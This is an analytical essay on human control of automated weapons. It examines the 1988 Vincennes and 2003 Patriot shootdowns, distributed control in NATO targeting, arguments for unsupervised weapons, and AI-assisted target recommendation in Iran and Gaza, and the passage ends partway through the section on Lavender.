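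## Air defence systems and the shootings of 1988 and 2003

Investigators have reconstructed how several air defence crews came to shoot down the wrong aircraft, so outsiders know more about these crews' routines than about those of most other operators of automated weapons. Bode and Watts used such cases to argue that armed forces already accept a weak standard of human control. American crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a British jet in 2003, and the official inquiries into these two cases are detailed enough to check that argument against.

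### From radar echo to launch

An air defence battery has radars, a command post with computers and a small crew, and missile launchers or guns. A search radar sends out radio pulses and receives echoes from objects in the air. The computers link successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, height, speed and heading.

The computer then classifies the track. The software of the Patriot, an American missile battery, compares the object's flight path, point of origin and route with stored descriptions of aircraft and several kinds of missile. The battery can also send a coded radio signal, called an identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogation, and a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may have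 failed or may use a code that the battery lacks.

Like other target profiles, these descriptions are a compromise. Engineers allow a range of speeds, heights and angles so that the software does not miss an unusual missile, but a friendly aircraft sometimes falls within that range.

If the object appears hostile and enters the area the battery protects, the computer ranks it against other threats, calculates where a missile could intercept it and selects a launcher. The operating mode determines how much of the decision the crew makes.

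| Mode | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Chooses the target, authorises the launch and manages the engagement |
| Semi-automatic (on the Patriot) | Also labels objects and supports the engagement | Makes the critical decisions, often relying on the computer's label |
| Automatic | Selects and ranks targets, and can fire within limits set beforehand | Switches the mode on, watches, and stops an attack if there is time |

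The main difference between the modes is that an attack can go ahead without any action by the crew in automatic mode but not in manual mode. Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. Descriptions of the Patriot's automatic mode conflict. According to one that Bode and Watts quote, a person still makes the final decision to launch. According to another, the battery can fire without further human action once the crew has set it to "ready".

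### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons, which are the last line of defence for a ship or base. Another eleven defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, they looked at how upgrades had added automatic functions. Where they could, they also recorded its response time and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much its crew can do. Russia's S-400, for example, reportedly responds within nine to ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once, which would leave its crew no time to deliberate about each one.

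Bode and Watts's main finding is that operators have moved from active control to supervision. In the Second World War, naval gunners followed aircraft by hand, even when the gunsight corrected their aim automatically. As aircraft and missiles became faster, engineers gave more of the work to computers. Supervisors may struggle to stay alert because they have so little to do, then have too much to do when something goes wrong. They also lose practice in the task and may not know how the computer reached its answer. Bode and Watts call the resulting role minimal but "impossibly complex".

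Bode and Watts describe control of this kind as "meaningless" in two senses. In a particular attack it lacks significance, because the system is too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate. It has also become less meaningful over time, as upgrades moved more of the decision from people to software. This historical claim is harder to establish, because the catalogue records what systems can do, and a crew may never use the automatic mode that an upgrade added. Bode and Watts acknowledge this difficulty, since they seldom know the rules of engagement, which tell a crew when it may fire.

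Bode and Watts want international law to require that, in each specific attack, human operators understand the system, understand the situation and are able to question the machine. An operator might question the machine's choice by checking it against another source of information, and should also be able to abort the attack. Read strictly, these conditions would rule out the automatic mode of a gun that fires within six seconds, because nobody can question a choice in that time. A navy could satisfy them only by counting what the crew understood and checked before switching the gun on, but Bode and Watts put most weight on control at the point of use.

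Their evidence about crews comes mainly from five failures involving four systems.

| Date | Event | Deaths | The crew's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | A US cruiser with the Aegis system shot down Iran Air 655 | 290 | The captain ordered the launch |
| March 2003 | A US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado | 2 | The crew launched after the software labelled the jet a missile |
| April 2003 | US Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 | 1 | Little public detail |
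| July 2014 | A Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines 17 over Ukraine | 298 | Operating mode uncertain |
| January 2020 | An Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines 752 over Tehran | 176 | Probably manual mode, with about ten seconds to decide |

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry learned about the American crew's decision to fire.

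The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles. The rules of engagement also allowed it to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said the battery had been following these self-defence rules when it misidentified the jet. The board therefore criticised the rules as not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the software had labelled as a missile.

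Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, which concentrated on generic threats rather than on those Iraq posed or on spotting false alarms. Bode and Watts add that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The US Army had become so confident in the automatic mode that it had reduced the training and experience of its crews.

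As the Tornado began its descent, the battery crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. Engineers had based the criteria for that label on many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The battery interrogated the Tornado's IFF and received no reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Ministry of Defence calls the battery "autonomous" because of this isolation, not because the weapon was automated.

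The crew had about one minute to decide, and it fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew with practice in handling false alarms might still have used that minute to ask the neighbouring battery about friendly aircraft, but this crew had little reason to doubt the symbol on its screen.

None of Bode and Watts's three conditions held. The army knew about the Patriot's classification problems before the war, but it treated them as a software fault that engineers would soon fix and did not explain them to operators. The crew could not see the wider situation and had no good independent source to check the system's label against. A person launched the missile, but the software's criteria and the crew's training had largely determined the decision. Of the five failures, this one best supports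 Bode and Watts's argument.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot learned that a radar had locked on to his aircraft, and he attacked the radar without knowing that it belonged to a Patriot battery.

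The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and the trust in software that went with them, would have suited a heavy missile attack but not a war in which Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented here for illustration, 41,000 flights would produce about four false missile labels alongside nine correct ones, and nearly a third of the labels would be wrong. With 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one label in 200 would be wrong. Because the symbol on the screen looks the same in both cases, a crew needs to know how many friendly aircraft are flying to judge how far to trust it.

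### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

In May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The frigate's captain had watched the jet approach and decided not to engage it. American commanders in the Persian Gulf then received revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that, under the new rules, captains did not have to wait until somebody shot at them and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews.

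On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air 655 took off at 9.47 a.m. from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used (Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*). The airliner had left 27 minutes later than any scheduled departure and was flying towards the cruiser inside a civilian air corridor. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes after learning of it to decide whether to fire.

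The crew had prepared more for an attack than for an encounter with an airliner. Commanders briefed every arriving ship on recent incidents, the rules and intelligence about Iranian plans, including a warning of an unusual attack around 4 July. Bode and Watts report that this was the first combat operation of an Aegis cruiser and that several senior members of the team were uncomfortable with their computerised roles. They also criticise the lack of planning for an aircraft that did not answer radio warnings, since a silent pilot could be hostile or could be an airline pilot listening to other channels.

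The ship's sensors recorded the airliner correctly, including its climb, but the displays made some of this information easy to misread. An operator who interrogated the aircraft's IFF saw a military code and reported it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. He had aimed the interrogation at the airport, and the setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved, so he may have picked up another aircraft's reply. Aegis also automatically changed the airliner's track number, apparently without Rogers noticing, and the old number went to an American jet landing on an aircraft carrier. Bode and Watts think this change probably contributed to the worst error, a report that the airliner was descending.

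The crew had designated the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the command centre challenged the identification. The *Vincennes* sent repeated warnings on military and distress frequencies and received no answer. The altitude reports that reached Rogers were still correct at 9.53 and 45 seconds. A crew member then began reporting that the aircraft was losing height, and three others believed this too, though perhaps not independently. Rogers gave the order to fire at 9.54 and 5 seconds, and all 290 people on board the aircraft died.

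Crowe argued that the errors probably did not change the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have counted as possibly hostile, and Rogers would still have had to protect his ship. Crowe had a stake in the question, because his own first announcement had been wrong about the airliner's speed, its altitude and whether it was in the air corridor (Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). The frigate *Sides*, which did not have Aegis, is evidence against his argument. Its captain saw the same radar data over a data link but did not fire, because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because the *Sides* was apparently not in the fight with the gunboats, in which Crowe names only the *Vincennes* and the frigate *Montgomery* as taking part.

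### Whether the Vincennes supports the argument

Bode and Watts attribute the disaster to the complexity of the interaction between people and machine. The track number and the IFF setting are good evidence for this. Even Crowe, who said that Aegis had "performed as designed", recommended changes to its displays and suggested that the large screen might show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

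But nobody on the *Vincennes* was merely approving a machine's choice. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and it was people who decided that this one was a fighter. Rogers weighed the evidence for minutes and reached the wrong conclusion. The Patriot crew went wrong by trusting a false label, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked correct data. Had they relied more on the altitude reading, Rogers would have had one reason fewer to fire. (Bode and Watts confuse the matter at one point by writing that the instruments showed the airliner descending.)

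*Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) discusses the *Vincennes* alongside Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rightly disbelieved a warning of American missiles. The two cases show that operators need to know when to doubt a machine, which is harder than doubting it more often. The cases support the demand that operators understand both the system and the situation, but they are weak evidence that automation has reduced people to supervisors.

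The official reaction does point to a norm, because Crowe explicitly judged that Rogers had done "what his nation expected of him". However, the conduct he approved was firing in self-defence when in doubt. That standard came largely from written rules, which commanders had revised after the attack on the *Stark*. A supporter of deliberative regulation could therefore cite the *Vincennes* as a case where different rules might have saved the airliner.

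### What a study of failures cannot show

Bode and Watts selected failures, so a researcher cannot calculate a success rate from their cases alone. That would also require counting the times the software was right, the times it was wrong and a person noticed, and the times a person wrongly overruled it.

In 2003, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Measured against all coalition flights, the rate of mistaken engagements is about one in 20,000. Neither figure measures how well the crews performed, because nobody has published the number of false alarms they rejected.

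Patriot operators may have correctly rejected many false labels in 2003. A reporter who accompanied Patriot units that year described screens that showed nonexistent missiles and labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. Patriots shot down only two friendly aircraft, so either the operators rejected other false labels or the software corrected them in time. Bode and Watts use this account to show how unreliable the labels were, but it may also contain their best evidence that operators controlled the system successfully.

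Automation's contribution to some of the failures is also uncertain. Bode and Watts infer that the Tor-M1 crew in Tehran was operating manually, because the software probably would not have mistaken an airliner for a cruise missile. They describe Korean Air Lines 007 in 1983 as a similar case, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot down that aircraft. People also misidentify airliners without automatic weapons, so fear, poor information and haste may explain some of what Bode and Watts blame on automation.

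The catalogue relies on public sources, such as manufacturers' brochures, government fact sheets and press reports. A manufacturer may exaggerate a system's autonomy to impress buyers and play it down for diplomats, and ministries rarely publish failed tests. Bode and Watts therefore call their entries indicative rather than definite.

### The case for speed and tight limits

Armed forces automated air defence because people were too slow. The US Navy began work in 1956 on a computer system to control its fleets' air defence, and the American military later fielded weapons that automate every step of an engagement, according to a history by the think tank CNAS (2021). In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that at today's speeds there was "no other answer" than artificial intelligence. The attack on the *Stark* shows that hesitation can be dangerous,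 although the ship's captain had time to act and chose not to.

Supporters of automation also point to the tight limits on these systems, including the crew's choice of when to switch to automatic mode. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accepted much of this reasoning in 2020, when it said that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control.

The argument from speed is convincing when a missile is a few seconds from a ship. Requiring a person to approve each shot would often mean losing the ship, and a sailor with no time to aim would have little meaningful control of a manual gun either. The argument is less convincing for the Patriot crew, which had about a minute, and for Captain Rogers, who had several minutes. Bode and Watts object that the demand for faster reactions becomes self-fulfilling, because each increase in automation leaves people less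 able to keep up. But enemy missiles would have become faster anyway, so automation explains only part of the pressure to react faster.

The argument from tight limits depends on whether the limits are tight in practice. On paper the Patriot could defend itself only against anti-radiation missiles, but the software's definition was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The crew of a ship that uses its gun only on the open sea can check that limit for itself, whereas software criteria protect pilots only as well as engineers have tested them against friendly aircraft.

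### What changed afterwards

After 1988 the US Navy spent seven years researching how people make decisions with such systems, and changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. Crowe also wanted officers to confirm or correct important reports, such as a report that an aircraft was losing altitude, before the captain acted on them. But he found no culpable conduct aboard the *Vincennes* and had one officer's administrative censure withdrawn.

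The British recommendations after the Tornado's loss were mostly technical. They included an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board went further and asked for a Patriot with "more operator oversight and control", which would require new software, displays and training.

The US Army changed the rules more than the training. Patriot crews now had to get specific permission from the air force's controlling authority before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had long worked on the Patriot at the Army Research Laboratory, wrote that this requirement "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave crews too little time to ask for it. Crews received somewhat longer training, but Bode and Watts say its form changed little. Experts at the laboratory designed tests of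 better training, but the army did not carry them out as planned.

The Pentagon's own advisers condemned the old routine, which counts against the idea that everyone regarded it as proper. The responses also support Bode and Watts's narrower claim that armed forces corrected particular faults without asking whether they had automated too much. A 1987 law had already required an "affirmative human decision" before American missile defences used lethal force. Nobody defined the phrase, and in Hawley's view the army could satisfy it with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. The written rule existed throughout, but it did not make the army train that person to question the software.

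### Loitering munitions and the drones in Ukraine

Loitering munitions can circle for a long time before they attack, so the need to react within seconds does not justify automating them. This makes them a useful test of whether the pattern extends beyond air defence. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) studied 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired, and their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

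Manufacturers advertise most of these models as requiring a person to authorise each strike, follow it over a data link and call it off if circumstances change. That is more control than the Patriot crew exercised in practice. The Harpy, an older Israeli munition, can attack radars without human intervention after launch, but it is unclear whether any force has used it that way. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two models, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

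They still conclude that sensor-based targeting appears to have weakened control. As these weapons fly further and stay airborne longer, operators find it harder to foresee when, where and against whom the weapons will use force. Armed forces also appear to have used them against people and in populated areas, where a mistaken target is more likely to be a civilian. In a shorter article, Bode and Watts (2023) say the munitions have set problematic precedents and call for binding rules.

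Individual incidents often leave the degree of human control unclear. Bode and Huelss cite a reported attack in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, in which Azerbaijan used an Israeli Harop against a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven people. The Harop has an autonomous mode for attacking radars, but a bus does not emit radar signals, so an operator probably chose the target rather than the autonomous mode.

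There is evidence of what loitering munitions can do and some evidence of harm, but little evidence of what their crews regard as proper control. The evidence of a norm is stronger for air defence, because inquiries have described the training and officials have judged the crews.

In Ukraine, radio jamming gives both sides a reason to use drones that complete an attack after losing contact with the operator. Weapons that finish an attack by themselves are not new. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that Ukraine has used successfully and that homes in on its target by infrared after launch. A drone that pursues only the vehicle its operator selected works similarly. Once contact is lost, the operator can no longer call off the strike if a civilian approaches. A drone that looks for another vehicle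 after losing the first would also choose its own target.

Bode and Watts's evidence from Ukraine ends in early 2023, so their study cannot establish which of these practices became routine there in 2025 and 2026. A manufacturer's claim that a drone can complete its own attack would not establish this either, since crews may leave the function switched off. Researchers would need to know how often crews use it, what instructors tell them to check first, and whether the drone is allowed to change targets. Inquiries as detailed as the one into the Tornado may never exist, because armies have less reason to investigate a strike on enemy territory than the loss of an ally's jet. Bode and Watts ask states to publish how they train the operators of loitering munitions, which would provide some of the missing information.

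## Planned air strikes and control shared among many people

The people who choose the target of a planned air strike may finish their work weeks before a pilot takes off, whereas an air defence crew detects an object, judges it and fires within minutes or even seconds. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2018) argues that the debate about human control should start from this planning process, which armed forces call targeting, rather than from the weapon. She attended targeting courses, watched exercises and spoke to more than fifty practitioners, including planners, intelligence officers, legal advisers and commanders. Few civilians get such access, but the Dutch defence ministry helped to commission the research and cleared the material for release, and exercises tend to show a process working as its designers intended.

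### From political guidance to an approved target

NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases. Before the first phase, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The table applies the phases to a military compound, the target in one of Ekelhof's examples.

| Phase | Who decides | What they decide |
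|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The joint force commander, who runs the campaign | What the attacks should achieve, and how much harm to civilians is too much |
| 2. Target selection | Intelligence staff and advisers prepare the file, and the commander approves it | Whether the compound is a lawful and useful target, and how urgent it is |
| 3. Choice of weapon | Specialists recommend | Which bombs to use, how many, and what harm to civilians to expect |
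| 4. Assignment | The joint force commander | Final approval, and which part of the force attacks |
| 5. Execution | Air force planners and the pilot | The details of the flight and the moment of release |
| 6. Assessment | The pilot and intelligence staff | Whether the strike worked and was lawful |

Selecting targets takes a lot of time and staff. Analysts study how the parts of an enemy system depend on one another, which can take months. At an oil refinery, for instance, a bomb on the wrong spot could start a fire that endangers people nearby and permanently ruins the plant. Other staff then check that the intelligence is correct, which NATO calls vetting. They also consider whether the attack would serve the commander's aims, comply with the law and the rules of engagement, or cause political trouble.

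Working groups review each target several times before it goes to a board of legal and political advisers and representatives of the armed services and member states. The commander can approve the target, reject it, or suspend it if there is too little intelligence. In the next phase, analysts estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander weighs that estimate against the expected military advantage.

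An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Ekelhof does not insist on the figure, but she argues that people select the target long before anyone uses a weapon, so a debate about the "critical functions" of weapons overlooks much of the selection.

### What the pilot knows at release

Ekelhof describes the attack on the compound in *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC blog post that gives her own views, not the organisation's. An F-16 carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to set coordinates by satellite navigation. The pilot's briefing includes a description of the compound, its coordinates, the intended point of impact, the recommended weapons and an estimate that the risk to civilians is low. The forecast is for heavy rain and a cloudy night sky.

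The pilot then follows a six-step cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "find" the compound, the pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach it. To "fix" it, the pilot would normally confirm what it is, but cannot see it through the cloud and so relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier checks. Tracking is easy because the compound does not move. The "target" step covers the law and the danger to civilians, but the commander's staff have already dealt with both, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates. Since the estimated risk is low, the pilot may not need to ask for permission to attack.

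A computer suggests the best moment to release the bomb, the pilot presses the release switch, and the bomb guides itself down. Afterwards the pilot may be able to report little more than whether it hit. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law, and on a mission against a target that appears at short notice, may not even know what kind of target it is.

Pressing the switch in this way might not count as control by Article 36's standard. Ekelhof thinks one could also argue that it does, because the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. But she considers this the wrong question, and asks instead whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions, which many people make at different times. She calls this "distributed control". In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she concludes that meaningful human control is neither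 the only nor the best way to describe the human role. In *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (2020), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli chart how decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels influence one another.

This is a convincing description of ordinary warfare. An inspector who watched only the cockpit would think nobody had considered the civilians near the compound, although analysts, lawyers and a commander all had.

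The example is less helpful for deciding how much control is enough. When planners have chosen an autonomous weapon's target, Amoroso and Tamburrini still want an operator to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The pilot above the clouds could not have confirmed this. Their rule may be too strict, since air forces already bomb this way, or people may have accepted less control over ordinary bombing than they realise. Ekelhof's fieldwork shows what armed forces do, so it cannot settle how much control they should have.

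Some evidence suggests that attention to the whole process also protects civilians better. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, examined recent battlefield experience and concluded that focusing on the "trigger pull" would not adequately protect civilians from autonomous weapons. It recommends a safety net of good practice in targeting, policy and testing. Ekelhof cites similar research on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on planning and training as well as on the aircraft. However, people flew those drones, so the findings may not fully apply to weapons that choose their own targets.

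### Why routines look better here than in air defence

Bode and Watts, who consider control at the point of use decisive, found that routines in air defence had weakened it. The routines Ekelhof describes for planned strikes include rechecking a file, justifying a target to a board and suspending the target when someone has doubts. The routines differ mainly because of the time available. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, while a targeting staff may have months.

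The two bodies of research therefore conflict less than they seem to. Ekelhof leaves the Patriot and the Phalanx out of her analysis because armed forces do not use an elaborate targeting process in self-defence. Bode and Watts also looked mainly at failures, while Ekelhof studied the normal process, partly in exercises.

Her favourable account does not even apply to all air strikes. NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. When that happens, staff have to respond to targets as they appear and go through the same steps in much less time.

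The contrast between written rules and operating routines is also less clear in targeting. NATO's doctrine is a written procedure, but it states that it "requires judgment in application". For example, it tells staff to vet the intelligence, but they need experience to recognise when a satellite image is too old or a doubt is serious enough to stop an attack. The US Air Force's doctrine warns that people absorbed in the daily routine can lose sight of the commander's aims, until the work becomes "blind target servicing". This warning implies that a routine can defeat the procedure it is supposed to carry out.

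The targeting board does not fit either conception well. Its members argue with one another about a particular target, so their work is hardly a non-verbal practice, but it is not public deliberation either because no outsider hears them. *Choking engine of war*, an article about targeting in the Iraq war, uses Schatzki's theory of practice to examine how people exercise agency in the process. That theory can cover the doctrine, the board's arguments and the staff's habits together. Such studies are still uncommon. According to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, the procedures and people involved in targeting have received far less attention than the technology.

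### Putting the judgment before the attack

If people control an ordinary bomb mostly through planning, they might control an autonomous weapon the same way. Roorda (2015) argued in *NATO's Targeting Process* that states could lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations, provided they followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use each weapon.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends the chain of human judgment back to engineers, whom Kwik's steps for commanders leave out. Engineers exercise judgment when they choose the training data and design the display. Commanders do so when they test the weapon in the field and limit its area, duration and targets. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control, because they may be tired or overloaded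 and the weapon may be too fast for them. The article calls on states to specify who exercises judgment, where and when. Otherwise, the term "embedded judgment" could be applied even when nobody is in charge during the attack.

*Meaningful Human Command*, a 2026 paper that proposes replacing the term "control", builds on how officers lead people. In Australian doctrine, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is the narrower task of seeing that subordinates carry out orders. Many Western forces practise "mission command", in which a commander states the aim and the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to decide how to proceed. The paper would extend mission command to machines, although it acknowledges that they meet several of its principles only in some contexts. The comparison is weakest on trust, because a lieutenant can see that an order no longer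 makes sense and, unlike a machine, can face a court for a crime. A commander can rely on a machine's judgment only as far as testing and strict limits justify.

In an earlier chapter, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt proposes "advance control directives", documents in which people with the authority to do so decide beforehand what a weapon may do. They resemble the advance care directives that patients can sign to tell doctors how to treat them if they later become unable to decide. To prepare a control directive, the people authorising it would watch simulations at a speed they can follow, slowing down a defence against cyberattacks and speeding up a long undersea patrol.

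This would give people time to deliberate, which they would not have during an attack. But patients mostly accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander who signs such a directive imposes risks on others. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous weapons will be predictable enough.

### Wood's case for weapons that nobody supervises

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, makes the stronger claim that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon, and permissibly use it, even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground, but cannot tell them from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also set it to switch off after an hour and to fire only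 if all its sensors detect a tank.

Wood borrows a distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the rules the weapon follows, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks human control requires people only in the policy loop. He says critics who demand control over each attack would also have to object to anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missile defences. He compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting. The soldier cannot be sure the building contains no civilians, but still controls the grenade.

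Wood's main criterion is whether the weapon extends its user's will. He worries more about software that recommends targets, because people may defer to it instead of using their own judgment, even though they formally approve every strike.

The comparison with mines and artillery counts against the claim that control always requires a person to act at the moment of attack. The comparison with a grenade is weaker, because a grenade explodes within seconds, in a place the soldier has just been watching. Wood himself says that precautions must increase with the time and distance between launch and impact.

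Wood's use of the word "control" is more problematic. He writes that someone who blindly fires a rifle into the air has meaningful control over it but is using it negligently. Later he says that users must be competent and able to foresee the results reasonably well. If blind firing counts as meaningful control, then such control is little evidence that an attack is acceptable. The stricter version is more plausible, but it makes control depend on how well the commander can predict the weapon's behavior and the conditions in the area. Wood excludes weapons that learn during use and assumes that states act in good faith. He adds that he is not necessarily recommending the weapons he discusses.

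### When the target changes after the decision

People who decide in advance cannot respond to something they did not foresee. Ekelhof mentions an enemy that uses a hospital as a command centre and then leaves. A week later, local people may be moving back in. If nobody checks the hospital again before the strike, a lawful plan can turn into an attack on civilians.

On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, attributes the deaths of at least 175 people to a "targeting error". Калинин (2026), in a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *Провал разведки и технологий*, writes that the Pentagon had relied on outdated data, satellite images and Maven, an AI system that helps American staff manage targeting. Σγούρδου (2026), in a Greek summary of CNN's reporting, *CNN*, writes that military personnel ignored warnings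 about old information in the target database. These accounts do not establish how much the software contributed.

If the reports are right, the decisive mistake happened while staff were preparing the target, which supports Ekelhof's view of where control lies. But the reports also count against her suggestion that a long process offers many chances to catch errors. Extra reviewers help only if they look at different evidence. Suppose two reviewers each miss one wrong entry in ten. If they check independently, both will miss only one in 100, but if the second consults the same database as the first, both will miss the same one in ten.

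One response is to repeat the check shortly before the attack. This matters most for targets listed before a war. According to RUSI, Israel keeps databases that track and update thousands of them. If 1% of the buildings on a list changed their use each month (a rate invented here for illustration), about 114 of every 1,000 entries last checked a year ago would be out of date, compared with about ten of every 1,000 checked a month ago. A force could give every entry an expiry date and refuse to attack targets whose entries have expired.

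Wood replies that nobody ever fully controls an outcome, since circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. That is true, but someone who can still call off an attack can respond to such a change, and a limit set in advance may not cover it. A late check adds little over an empty stretch of sea, but it could save many lives on a street where people come and go.

### Who answers for a shared decision

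Shared control may also leave nobody responsible. The pilot trusts the commander, the commander trusts the board, and the board trusts an analyst who may have used an old photograph. Ekelhof writes that each link in the chain limits the decisions of the next, and that adding autonomous technology could shift responsibility to superiors or developers, or lead to a lack of accountability.

Bode and Huelss are more pessimistic, expecting that when people and machines share agency, decisive parts of that agency will probably be inaccessible to human reasoning. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, likewise warns against treating shared agency as a straightforward problem. After the Minab strike, the public could not tell who was responsible. Four months later, the American government had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of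 its investigation, according to the Associated Press's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026).

Those who want humans to exercise control during planning reply that command already solves this problem, because a commander remains accountable for what subordinates do. Devitt's directives would connect each use of a weapon to the people who authorised it. Kwik's steps in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also end with accountability. His thesis, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, examines how commanders can use existing targeting frameworks to keep attacks lawful.

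These proposals would make it clear whom to ask, but in a long chain each person may know too little to be convicted of a war crime. The reported warnings before Minab matter because anyone who received them and went ahead knew something was wrong. An investigator would therefore learn more from a record of who last checked the target, when, and against what evidence than from the name of the person who launched the missile. Such a record would help the victims' families little if the government holding it kept it secret.

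## Target-recommendation software in Gaza

In the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to propose people and buildings in Gaza as targets, and officers formally approved each attack. This procedure complies with a rule requiring human approval, but how much control the approval provides depends on what the officers do before approving an attack.

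The best-known programs, Lavender and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, accepts this but argues that the programs cause similar problems. Officers can hardly verify how the software reached a result, it argues, and the software's apparent neutrality encourages them to trust it. Researchers who study automated warfare, such as the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, have therefore studied these programs too. An officer who approves the single target a program proposes is at level 3 on Sharkey's scale.

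### How the programs find targets

Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their study of Lavender, that the program gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group or be close to one. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, starts with a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status is unknown. The software uses data on phones, movements, payments and family ties to find traits the known militants share, then scores everyone else by their resemblance to those militants. Officers then set a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets.

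A high score therefore means that a person resembles the people in the training data. Human Rights Watch lists traits that may raise the score, such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though people who flee bombing also change both.

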